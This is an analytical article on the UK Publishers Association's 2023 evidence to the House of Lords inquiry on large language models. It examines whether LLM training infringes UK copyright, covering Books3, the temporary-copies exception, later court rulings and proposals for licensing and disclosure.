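# The UK Publishers Association's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

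## The inquiry, the law in 2023 and the association's written submission

In 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The Publishers Association, the trade body for UK book, journal and educational publishers, gave evidence. It argued that developers were copying published work without permission, that UK law forbids this, and that the government should intervene. Developers denied breaking the law. Much of the dispute is about which kinds of copying a 1988 statute allows.

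### The association and the committee

The Publishers Association has over 140 members, and a council of 20 drawn from the membership governs it. Some members have a stake in AI as well as in copyright. One is the academic publisher Elsevier, whose parent company, RELX, builds generative AI into its products, as Richard Mollet of RELX explained in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Brigid Evans of the education company Pearson chairs the AI taskforce that the Publishers Association launched for its members in 2023. Given these members' interests, the association unsurprisingly argued for licensing and presented itself as supportive of AI.

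The committee considers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. It had thirteen members at the time and was chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston. Dan Conway, the association's chief executive, had already introduced his organisation to the committee in October 2022, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Such committees question witnesses and publish recommendations, to which the government replies. They cannot change the law or give a binding ruling on what it means, so the committee did not test the association's legal claims as a court would have.

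The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), and set out to examine what needed to happen over the next one to three years. The call for evidence contained six questions, on the technology's prospects, regulation and other countries' approaches. None mentioned copyright, though one line of background text described intellectual property rights over training data as uncertain. Rightsholders (the authors, publishers and others who own the copyright in works) raised the subject, and it received its own chapter in the inquiry's final report.

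The deadline for written evidence was 5 September 2023, according to UK Parliament. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held its first oral session on 12 September, as Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models* (2023) reported, and its seventh, on copyright and data privacy, on 7 November. In all, the committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of submissions. It published its findings on 2 February 2024 in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

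### How training uses text

A developer begins by collecting text. Automated programs called web crawlers visit websites and download what they find. Developers also use ready-made collections, one of which, Books3, consists of pirated books. Both methods put a copy of the text on a machine that the developer owns or rents. The developer then removes menus, advertisements and duplicates and saves the result, which usually creates another copy.

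Next, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses a table to give each token a number. "Publishing" might become "publish" and "ing". A chapter of a novel is now a long string of numbers, but the same table can usually turn the string back into the chapter, so the work is still there in coded form.

During training itself, the computer loads a stretch of tokens into memory and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely next time. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers often then do fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for particular tasks.

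Training produces a set of weights. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that a model may not "hold" the works themselves, citing the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz's view that the finished model contains only statistical representations of its training data. The committee was more cautious about the earlier stages, writing that extracting data from websites and moving it to processing platforms may involve "some form of temporary copy".

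That phrase covers copies that last for very different lengths of time. A batch of tokens may stay in a chip's memory for a fraction of a second, while the downloaded collection it came from can remain on a disk for years and be used to train later models. Anyone making a legal argument about training has to specify which of these copies they mean.

### The right to copy and its exceptions

The main UK copyright statute is the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (the 1988 Act). Section 16 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy the work in the United Kingdom. Anyone else who copies all or a substantial part of it needs a licence or an exception. Section 17 defines copying broadly to include storing a work electronically in any medium and making copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. This covers even a copy that lasts a fraction of a second, so any defence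 for the developer has to come from the exceptions.

One exception concerns text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large collections of text or data to find patterns. Section 29A, which ministers added in 2014, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis solely for non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable, and may not pass the copy on or use it for anything else without the owner's permission. Publishers cannot enforce contract terms that prevent such copying. The exception covers a university team tracing changes of vocabulary across a thousand novels, but not a company training a model for sale. A pirated collection would be a problem even for the university, because the exception requires lawful access.

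The other candidate is the temporary copies exception in section 28A, which ministers added in 2003 to carry out an EU directive. It applies to literary works, including books and articles, but leaves out computer programs and databases, so it gives no cover for the software code that many LLMs also train on. A copy has to meet every one of these conditions:

- It is temporary, and also "transient or incidental". A transient copy is short-lived, and an incidental one is a by-product of some other operation.
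- It is "an integral and essential part of a technological process". The process could not work properly without it.
- Its sole purpose is to enable either of two things: the transmission of the work in a network between third parties by an intermediary, as when an internet provider's equipment relays a page, or a lawful use of the work. A use is lawful if the rightsholder permits it or the law does not restrict it.
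- It has no independent economic significance. The condition concerns the copy, and asks whether the copy has value of its own beyond the use that it enables. The market value of the book does not settle the matter.

Under the 1988 Act, the exceptions "are to be construed independently of each other", so a commercial developer that cannot rely on section 29A may still try section 28A. By the end of 2023, no UK court had decided whether a developer could rely on section 28A for an LLM.

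The law had nearly changed in 2022, when the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright policy, proposed extending the TDM exception to mining for any purpose, including commercial mining. A developer with lawful access to a text could then have copied it for analysis without a licence, and publishers would have lost the fee. It is unclear how much the technology industry wanted this. Hayleigh Bosher, a reader in intellectual property law at Brunel University London, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that many technology firms had not chosen the broadest option in the IPO's consultation.

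The committee attacked the plan in an earlier report on the creative industries, *At risk: our creative future*, on the ground that it undercut business models that depend on copyright. The government's reply of April 2023 confirmed that it would no longer pursue a "broad copyright exception", and a working group under the IPO was to draft a voluntary code of practice instead. (The idea later returned with an opt-out attached, a right for owners to object, and by March 2026 the government had stopped favouring that version too, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).)

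After the withdrawal, a commercial developer in the UK in the summer of 2023 had to either get a licence for the copyright text it used or argue that section 28A covered each copy it made. The withdrawal also meant that the committee had already sided with rightsholders on the most closely related question before the new inquiry began.

### The written submission

The association's written submission is numbered LLM0067. Searches have not found its text, so its contents are known only from the committee's report, which attributes very little to it. In paragraph 230, the committee says that many developers had used large amounts of human-made content, that it had heard much of this was done without permission or payment, and that many contributors thought allowing it was morally unfair and economically short-sighted. A footnote lists seventeen submissions in support, including LLM0067 and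 those of Getty Images, the Society of Authors and the Copyright Licensing Agency.

The report therefore cites LLM0067 only alongside other submissions and attributes no separate argument to it. Where the copyright chapter gives the association's views in any detail, it cites Conway's oral evidence. The association also made a second submission, LLM0117, which the chapter does not cite and whose text is also hard to find. The association seems to have sent it after the November hearing, because its number is higher than those of the submissions from Bosher and the law firm Clifford Chance, whose witnesses appeared alongside Conway.

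### The response to the AI white paper

The Publishers Association's nearest detailed statement is *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023), its response to a government consultation that closed on 21 June 2023, about two weeks before the Lords inquiry opened. The government's white paper had set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and contestability and redress) for existing regulators to apply, at first without any new statutory duty. The association called the "total exclusion of intellectual property" the white paper's primary flaw. It proposed a further principle, compliance with all UK law including intellectual property law, and a central function in government to see that developers complied.

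The association stated categorically that training on copyright content requires a licence from the rightsholder, and it wanted the government to say so. Its response does not mention the temporary copies exception, the point a developer would be most likely to contest. The response refers to growing evidence of "industrial-scale IP infringements" but names no model, dataset or infringed book, so it is better evidence of what the association wanted than of what developers had done. These omissions are partly due to the consultation form, which limited many answers to two or three sentences.

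The association also demanded redress for rightsholders whose work developers had already used, "including retrospectively". Copyright owners could already sue for damages if training infringed their copyright when it took place, subject to the usual six-year time limit. But a publisher who cannot see a training dataset will struggle to show that its books are in it. To address this, the association proposed giving regulators and ombudsmen more powers and money to enforce existing law, and letting the central function compel AI companies to report their input sources. If a court held that training does not infringe copyright, payment for past use would need new legislation.

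The association also wanted the IPO to take the lead in making clear "across the board" that training requires a licence, and to help ensure that developers seek licences and do not infringe copyright. The IPO could publish guidance within its existing role, though this would not bind a court. Policing developers would be a new role, because copyright owners in the UK enforce their rights mainly by suing. The association seems to have recognised this, since elsewhere in the response it gives "an intellectual property regulator" as an example of what the government's framework lacked.

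Of the association's demands, the one about models built abroad goes furthest beyond the law as it stood. The association alleges that AI platforms were already training systems in particular foreign territories in "a blatant attempt to circumvent" UK rules, but it names no platform or territory. It proposes that foundation models (general-purpose models such as LLMs) established abroad should have to comply with UK law as a condition of offering services in the UK, and it points to similar requirements in the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. But section 16 of the 1988 Act covers only acts done in the United Kingdom. A company that copies a British novel onto a server in California does not breach the exclusive right to copy under UK law, however many British customers it later serves. Enforcing the existing statute more firmly would therefore not close the gap the association had identified,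 and a duty to "comply with UK law" would change little unless Parliament also required foreign training to meet UK standards.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

Ten weeks later, and a week before the inquiry's deadline for written evidence, Conway wrote to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, about the AI Safety Summit that the government would host that autumn. The letter, the Publishers Association's *Global Summit on AI* (2023), is dated 29 August 2023 and describes publishing as a £7 billion industry with 70,000 employees. Conway made "one request", which was for the government to make a strong statement, at the summit or in parallel with it, that UK intellectual property law should be respected when AI systems ingest any content and that developers should obtain a licence in advance.

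This request was modest compared with the June response, as it included no new regulator or powers to compel disclosure. A statement would have required little of the government and changed no law, but it would have committed ministers on the disputed point. Few developers would object to the principle that they should respect intellectual property law, since they maintained that they already did. But saying that they must always obtain a licence first assumes that no exception covers commercial training.

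In October the association repeated its call for government action in a joint statement with the Society of Authors, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society and the Association of Authors' Agents. The Publishers Association says it had already submitted its written evidence by then, and was then invited to appear before the committee. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), the notice for the 7 November session, listed the legal considerations around using copyright works as training data among its possible questions. Conway answered that afternoon that LLMs were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale".

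## The claim that training infringes copyright

### The hearing of 7 November 2023

At an earlier session, Google had said that it always tried to comply with intellectual property law when training its models, and Amazon and Meta had agreed. When Lord Foster of Bath read out these statements, Conway told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, "Respectfully, they are not currently compliant with IP law." As evidence, he cited Books3, which he described as 120,000 pirated titles that LLMs had ingested, and the models' output, which in his view could only come from published books. The association had also talked to technical experts, and it contended that developers infringed copyright when they collected, stored and handled text.

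No developer of a general-purpose model was on the panel. Conway appeared with Hayleigh Bosher, Richard Mollet of RELX, and Arnav Joshi, a Clifford Chance lawyer who spoke about data protection and left the copyright question to the others. Bosher said that she represented neither side, and agreed that developers who copy without a licence infringe copyright. Mollet agreed that there was strong evidence that copyright was not always upheld. His support was not independent of Conway's, because RELX owns Elsevier, a member of the association, but RELX also develops AI and so had some reason to resist an unworkable rule.

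Bosher was more cautious than Conway about how widespread infringement is. She did not want to say that all AI infringes, because developers disclose so little about what they train on. When the chair asked her for an example of a developer that had not sought a licence, she named only Musiio, apparently as a company that had obtained licences.

Conway did not set his argument out formally, but it needs five premises:

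1. Developers fed published books into their models.
2. Doing so makes copies, when developers collect, store and handle the text.
3. Copying a book requires the rightsholder's permission.
4. No exception in the 1988 Act covers the copying.
5. The copying falls under UK law.

If one of these is false for a particular model, its developer has not infringed UK copyright in the way that Conway alleged.

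### Books3 and the evidence of ingestion

Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, released Books3, a collection of plain-text files taken from a pirate site, in 2020. The Bookseller, reporting on the hearing, credited the Atlantic magazine with exposing it. The Atlantic's Alex Reisner put the collection at more than 170,000 books in August 2023, and at about 183,000 a month later, when the magazine made a searchable list. The collection contains 196,640 files. Conway gave no source for his figure of 120,000, which is lower than any of these and may have understated his case.

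Several developers had used the collection. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model lists Books3 among the training data. Bloomberg used it for BloombergGPT, and the research group EleutherAI used it for GPT-J. Later litigation in the United States revealed that Anthropic had downloaded it too. Conway's first premise is hard to dispute in the case of these developers. But he was speaking about LLMs in general, and of the three companies that Lord Foster quoted, Books3 was good evidence only against Meta. OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on.

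Conway had to rely on outputs when developers had not disclosed their training data, and outputs are weaker evidence than he suggested. A model that can summarise a novel may have learned the plot from reviews, study guides and fan sites. Long passages of exact text are much better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance, but they may still have come from a website that quoted the book. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 by removing a character's name from a passage and asking the model to restore it. GPT-4 succeeded with many novels still in copyright, but it did best on books whose text appears often on the web. Outputs also cannot show whether the developer bought, borrowed or pirated a book. A model may fail to recite a book that it was trained on, since models memorise only part of their training data.

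### Which steps make copies

Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked Conway how collecting, storing and handling text amounted to copying. He replied that a developer has to make copies to process the data. This is right for the early stages, since section 17 of the 1988 Act counts a downloaded or tokenised book as a copy.

The serious disagreement is about the finished model. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), which Google funded, repeats Andres Guadamuz's earlier point that a model holds statistical representations and not the works. It argues that training is not reproduction as such, because training encodes patterns and does not fix protected expression, but adds that more evidence about the technical steps would be valuable. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) concludes instead that training may involve acts of reproduction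 under EU law.

Conway's argument did not depend on this point, because if a developer downloaded and stored a pirated novel, it made a copy, whatever its model later contained. The model's contents matter when the developer downloaded the novel abroad and only the model reached the UK.

### Permission, and the comparison with reading

Microsoft and OpenAI disputed the claim that training infringes copyright. The committee's final report records Microsoft's argument that mining publicly available works does not infringe, and should not require a licence, if the developer has accessed them legally. Microsoft did not want copyright to obstruct copying that is technically necessary for learning facts and concepts. OpenAI said that it complied with the applicable laws and that copyright law does not forbid training.

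Microsoft's argument starts from the sound principle that copyright protects an author's expression, so anyone may take the facts from a history book. But a person who photocopies the whole book to extract its dates has still copied the book. The history of UK legislation also counts against Microsoft, since ministers would have had little reason to create the TDM exception, or the IPO to propose widening it, if copying for analysis never needed permission. As a description of UK law in 2023, Microsoft's position depends on the temporary copies exception, and it makes more sense as a view of what the law should be.

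Harding had put the developers' case to the witnesses more simply. Earlier evidence, she said, had presented copyright as a distinction between reading and copying, and it was unclear which an LLM does. Bosher disliked the comparison. A person who reads a book looks at it and may remember it, she said, whereas an AI system "is reproducing it, typically for commercial purposes". She then argued that copyright exists to pay creators so that they go on creating. A reader enjoys the story, but a developer uses a large body of other people's work to build a business. She considered the developer's purpose relevant, but not the method.

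The first part of her reply is the stronger one. A developer that downloads a book makes a copy that the 1988 Act restricts, whereas a human reader does not. Developers' commercial purpose might be a reason for Parliament to want them to pay, but it does not show that they infringe copyright. A plumber who reads a manual to earn more money does not infringe, while someone who photocopies a whole novel for a friend probably does, even without seeking a profit. Commercial purpose matters in UK law mainly when a court considers an exception, such as the one for non-commercial TDM.

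### The temporary copies exception

Conway himself raised the defence that developers might argue they make only temporary copies, because they delete the text after training. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the exception for temporary copies did not fully apply, because it required that "the original work should not have any economic value", and his industry would argue that its works had such value.

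Conway misstates the condition in section 28A, which concerns the economic significance of the copy rather than the value of the work. On Conway's version, the exception would cover almost nothing, since nearly every book or article on sale is worth something. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice, answering a question from the UK Supreme Court, held that the temporary copies a browser makes when a subscriber reads a newspaper online need no separate licence, even though the publisher sells the articles.

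His conclusion can still be defended on other grounds, at least for the stored collection of text. A file that sits on a disk for months is not transient, and deleting it at the end of the project probably does not make it so. In the 2009 *Infopaq* case, about a company that scanned newspaper articles to find keywords, the Court of Justice said that a transient copy must last only as long as the process needs, and that the process must delete it automatically. The collection is hardly incidental either, because the developer builds it deliberately. It may also have value of its own, since the developer can reuse it to train another model.

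The copies in a chip's memory during training are harder for publishers to challenge, because they are transient and training cannot work without them. A developer could argue that they serve a lawful use, since copyright does not restrict learning statistical patterns. In a second *Infopaq* ruling, in 2012, the Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning about copies made to help people write summaries of articles. Under the same ruling, however, the exception does not apply if the temporary copies generate profit beyond that from the lawful use. It is not obvious how a court would separate these two kinds of profit for an LLM. Both rulings predate Brexit and still carry weight in UK courts, although the senior courts can depart from them.

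Conway's argument still holds after the correction against a developer that keeps a stored collection, as developers normally do when training LLMs, because a defence for the last step would not excuse the earlier ones. The argument is much weaker against a developer that passes text directly through training and keeps nothing. Bosher argued more broadly that the exceptions for transient or incidental copies were narrow and did not apply to LLMs, according to Brunel University London's *HoL Communications and Digital Committee*.

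### Where the copying takes place

The premise that UK law applies is the weakest of the five. Lord Foster asked how Google and the others could say that they complied, and Mollet answered that they were "operating in a different jurisdiction". Mollet said that some people maintained US law allowed unlicensed training, but that RELX's own lawyers thought they were wrong. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, told the committee that fair use protected its activities in the United States. Under this US doctrine, a court can excuse unlicensed copying after weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work.

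UK law has no equivalent general defence. But section 16 of the 1988 Act covers only copying done in the UK, so a company that does all its copying in America does not need a UK defence. Conway did not tell the committee about any server, office or training run in the UK. His evidence could therefore be right about what developers did with books and still not show a breach of UK law.

Lord Foster returned to the problem in the session's last question, number 63. He asked which country's law would apply to each stage if a developer used one of Lord Hall's books without permission to build a model in the United States, and someone then adapted the model for a particular purpose in the UK. Bosher replied that it is generally possible to sue where the harm occurs, depending on the case. Lord Foster asked whether Lord Hall would have to sue in every country, and the chair invited Bosher to answer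 in writing.

The place of harm can help determine which court hears a claim, but it does not make copying in California an infringement of UK copyright. In Lord Foster's example, US law governs the original copying. An English court may be able to hear a claim about that copying, as the Supreme Court held in 2011 in a dispute over *Star Wars* helmets, but it would apply US law, including fair use. If the British company copies the book onto a machine in the UK for fine-tuning, UK law applies to that new copy.

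If the company fine-tunes the model only on its own records, Lord Hall has to rely on secondary infringement. The 1988 Act forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" when they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Lord Hall would have to persuade a court that an AI model counts as an infringing copy.

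### The courts since 2023

The photo agency Getty Images brought this kind of claim against Stability AI in the High Court. It had originally also sued over the training itself, but by trial it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its main remaining argument, as described by Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was that Stability AI had brought into the UK a model whose creation would have infringed Getty's copyright if it had taken place there.

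Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded model is not exempt merely because it has no physical form (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But according to Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment*, she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, even though the developer had trained it on them abroad.

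The ruling bears on whether a finished model is a copy and how far UK law reaches. It does not affect Conway's claims about collecting and storing text. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* explains that the judge added wording to her later order to make clear that she had not ruled on primary infringement. Since then, no UK court appears to have decided whether the temporary copies exception covers LLM training.

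Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain a copy of the work. The judge thought this point could have "far-reaching ramifications", according to Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment has been reported yet. If Getty wins, a publisher could challenge a foreign model in the UK without showing that the model contains copies of its books. The court would then have to consider whether making that model in the UK would have infringed copyright, and the temporary copies exception would become important again.

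A Munich court reached a different conclusion about models a week after the High Court's ruling. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this was reproduction, and that the German TDM exception did not cover it. According to Mills & Reeve, OpenAI said it intended to appeal, but there seems to have been no result. The judgment supports the view that a model can contain copies, but only of works it has memorised well enough to reproduce.

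GEMA won again in July 2026, when the same court ruled that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright and owed damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some information but still holds the song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It also examined US fair use at length and found that training in the United States had infringed copyright. This last finding is close to what Lord Foster was asking about, although it depended partly on German rules that let GEMA bring the claim in Germany.

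*Bartz v Anthropic*, which three authors began in 2024, is the US case most closely connected to Books3. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyright books was not illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The case strongly supports Conway on ingestion and on the importance of how developers acquire and store books. It goes against him on training itself, but only under US law.

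Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The settlement covers only books from two pirate libraries other than Books3, and only titles with a timely US copyright registration, so many British authors get nothing from it. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the administrators expected to send the first payments by 15 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

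Alsup's view of training does not settle US law. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). RELX's lawyers were therefore right to doubt that US law allows all unlicensed training.

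Mollet's claim about EU law was weaker. He had told the committee that UK and EU law were both "pretty clear" that commercial miners need permission, though he later acknowledged that EU rightsholders must expressly reserve their rights. On 3 November 2026, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice that the EU's TDM exception generally permits LLM training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, so they could not use Books3.

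Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concludes that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. This conclusion is more useful to Conway's argument than Szpunar's later analysis of the exception. The UK has no commercial TDM exception for those acts, so a UK court that agreed with him would still have to decide whether section 28A excuses them. His opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which has yet to give judgment. He also advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

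## The remedies: permission, payment and disclosure

### The four demands

Baroness Harding asked the witnesses how to stop LLMs from breaking copyright law and ensure that rightsholders are rewarded. Conway told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there should be a process of "permission, transparency, remuneration and attribution". Developers would ask permission before ingesting a work, disclose both what they had already ingested and what they ingested from then on, pay the creator or rightsholder, and credit sources in the model's output.

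The first three demands depend on one another. A publisher that cannot refuse permission has little to bargain with, so it would have to take whatever fee the developer offered. If it cannot see what the developer used, it cannot tell whether the developer ignored a refusal or paid for everything it took. Disclosure alone does not earn authors any money, but Bosher said that they want to know about the ingestion of their work so that they can enforce their rights.

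Attribution is less closely tied to licensing. Conway linked it to a problem Mollet had described, in which researchers asked Elsevier for papers that did not exist because ChatGPT, after its launch, had invented the citations. A developer could license every book it used and still have this problem, since a model's weights do not normally record which book a sentence came from. Attribution is easier with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents to answer a question and can cite the ones it finds. Conway did not distinguish between RAG and answers generated from the weights alone.

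### Direct deals and collective licences

Conway wanted the market to provide the licences and expected two kinds. The owner of a large and valuable collection, such as a clinical database or the Harry Potter books, would negotiate directly with a developer. Smaller publishers and AI companies often cannot do such deals themselves, so they would use voluntary collective licensing, in which one body licenses the works of many rightsholders and shares out the fees. Conway acknowledged that no such collective licence was on the market yet.

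Mollet thought some of the system already existed, because scientific publishers had sold text and data mining licences to researchers and large companies for years. But those customers want journals from a known set of publishers, while the developer of a general-purpose model wants almost every kind of text.

The committee's final report records OpenAI's objection that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". That may well be true, but it shows only that developers need these works, and companies can usually be expected to pay for what they need. The IP Federation, a UK industry body, raised the more serious question of whether licensing so much data is feasible.

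In December 2025, Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include many of the largest AI developers, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's later inquiry into AI and copyright. He said that developers could not strike a deal with every web page, and that any single page was worth practically nothing to them. Viscount Colville, who works in television, replied that broadcasters have to clear their rights however complicated it is. Sinclair answered that clearing rights was impossible with billions of sources.

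Sinclair is probably right about the open web, but books are much easier to license. Publishers' Licensing Services represents over 4,500 publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society represents about 130,000 authors, so a developer could cover much of British publishing with a few contracts. No similar body represents the owners of billions of web pages. Conway's model therefore suits his members better than it does the other people whose text developers collect.

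Even a workable licence costs money, and a developer can avoid a UK licence by training abroad. Sinclair cited a study his association had commissioned, which valued a commercial text and data mining exception at £1 billion to £2 billion a year in UK investment. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said start-ups could not afford the deals that large companies were making.

In *Written evidence (LLM0039)*, the Creators' Rights Alliance warned the 2023 inquiry that large publishers might pressure freelancers into licensing their work for AI "on a ‘take it or leave it’ basis", and insisted that individual creators should decide. Conway spoke of payment to "the creator or the rights holder" but didn't say who would decide if the two disagreed.

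### Finding out whether a novel was used

Lord Hall asked what transparency would look like for a copyright owner, and whether an owner could cope with it. Conway said that, at a minimum, authors should be able to ask a developer whether it had trained on their work and get an answer. He also suggested a central repository, which rightsholders could search by citations and metadata (details such as title and author) instead of asking about each work.

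Suppose a novelist wants to know whether developers used her 2015 novel. Under the minimum rule, she has to write to OpenAI, Google, Meta and every other developer she can think of, and again when they release new models. If a developer answers no, she cannot check whether that is true. In 2023 none of them had to reply, although data protection law gave her a right to ask what personal data they held about her.

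A novelist could search the repository once for her title. If it appears, she learns which developer used it and perhaps which dataset it came from. She can then ask for a fee, join a collective claim or go to court. This works well if the developer used a collection of whole books such as Books3. If a web crawler picked up three chapters from a fan site, the developer's records may contain only the site's address, and someone would have to match that address to the novel. Conway did not say who would do this, who would run the repository or how it would bind foreign developers.

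In a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, 77% did not know whether AI developers had used their work, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*.

Google DeepMind objected that the quantity of data would make record-keeping difficult. Mollet had anticipated this argument, telling the committee that LLM developers already handled large amounts of data and that one who did not know what was in its system was hardly acting responsibly. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, similarly argued in *Written evidence (LLM0071)* that developers had designed the product themselves and should have built in licensing, record-keeping and disclosure from the start.

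This is a good answer on record-keeping, which developers control. It is less convincing on licensing, because a developer cannot get a licence from an owner it cannot find, however it designs its system.

Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained and used to work at Stability AI, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025. He said developers keep records of where they got their data because they will need them for the next model. OpenAI had published a list of the 1,000 websites it used most for GPT-2. He wanted developers to disclose enough for an outsider to rebuild the dataset, including the web addresses, the dates and the filtering rules.

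A week later Sinclair told the committee that this view was too narrow. He said a legal duty to list every source would mean publishing billions of addresses and would help attackers who plant harmful text for models to learn from. He preferred a summary, as in the EU. But a summary would rarely help the novelist unless it named a dataset that contained her book. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS) suggested that developers could give the details confidentially to those negotiating a licence. This would reduce the security risk, but Newton-Rex objected that most individual authors would then never see the details.

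### Opt-in and opt-out

An opt-in system requires developers to get permission before they use a work, while an opt-out system lets them use it unless the rightsholder objects. When the chair asked which was better for creators, Bosher said that copyright starts from permission, so an opt-out makes sense only as part of an exception. She added that an opt-out comes too late for a model already trained on the work and can only keep the work out of the next one.

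Mollet was more relaxed about the EU's opt-out for commercial mining, telling the committee that it "operates tolerably well", though it was early days. He said publishers can put a machine-readable notice on their own platforms that gives crawlers either a refusal or directions to a licence, but the technology for marking individual works elsewhere on the internet was not yet ready. Publishers have developed standards for these notices, including TDM Rep, according to Publishers Weekly's *A Delicate Balance* (2025).

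RELX runs its own platforms, which probably explains some of Mollet's optimism. Newton-Rex said people without their own platforms can't always opt out. He composes choral music, and choirs buy his scores, record them and broadcast the recordings without consulting him, so he never gets the chance to opt those recordings out. He had also run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out. He put this down to missed emails and confusion about the consequences.

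Sinclair cited a very different figure. The Reuters Institute found in 2023 that 48% of news publishers were blocking OpenAI's crawler. The two figures are compatible because news publishers have technical staff and control the websites they want to protect, while individual creators often have neither advantage. Opt-outs may therefore work tolerably for a company like RELX but badly for most of the authors it publishes.

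Rightsholders' organisations have since become more opposed to opt-outs. In October 2026 a coalition that included the News/Media Alliance (2026) told Australia's prime minister that experience in the EU showed opt-outs "don’t work in practice".

### The legislative handbrake

Harding then asked how the UK could get to the situation the witnesses wanted. Mollet doubted that the two sides were far apart, since companies were already discussing a voluntary code with the IPO. Conway supported the talks but expected them to "run aground" unless technology companies first acknowledged that copyright applied. He wanted the government to say so urgently in a set of high-level principles, with "a legislative handbrake" in case the talks failed.

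The plan depended on the threat of legislation. A developer that believes it may copy books for free gains nothing by signing a code that makes it pay, unless it expects Parliament to impose something worse. But Conway did not say what the legislation would contain or when the talks would count as having failed, so developers could reasonably hope to outlast the talks, which did fail early in 2024. Later in the session, Conway went further and asked policymakers to make the principles "binding", which a government statement could not do without legislation.

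Conway was "very wary" of leaving the question to the courts. He said litigation might last a decade and keep changing the requirements, and each case would usually involve one set of rightsholders and one company with its own models. Bosher agreed that a judgment might settle a particular case without making the law clear in general. Mollet also disliked litigation, because of the cost, but unlike them he thought the government was right not to hurry into regulation. He said companies should regulate themselves while the market developed, and legislation could follow where necessary. RELX was able to wait because it already had content to sell and its own AI products.

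Conway's warning about the courts has held up well. The American rulings conflict and Getty's case left British law unsettled, while Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, lists an Indian outcome that treated training as fair dealing. But ministers have not been much quicker. In October 2026 the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee complained in *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the creative industries minister, that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take, and asked which minister was now in charge of the subject.

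Litigation has also helped rightsholders by encouraging licensing, a benefit that Conway did not mention. GEMA brought its case over song lyrics partly to prompt licensing negotiations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), and Newton-Rex said that some AI companies buy licences because they expect a lawsuit.

### The licensing market by 2026

The association published its account of the market, *Content Superpower*, in March 2026. According to UKSG's *Content Superpower* (2026), publishers had licensed content for text and data mining for a decade and for AI training by 2023, and the number of publishers active in the market would almost double during 2026. Lewis Silkin reported that the association said the market was worth "many multiples of public estimates", and that technology firms, mostly American, were signing deals worth millions of pounds.

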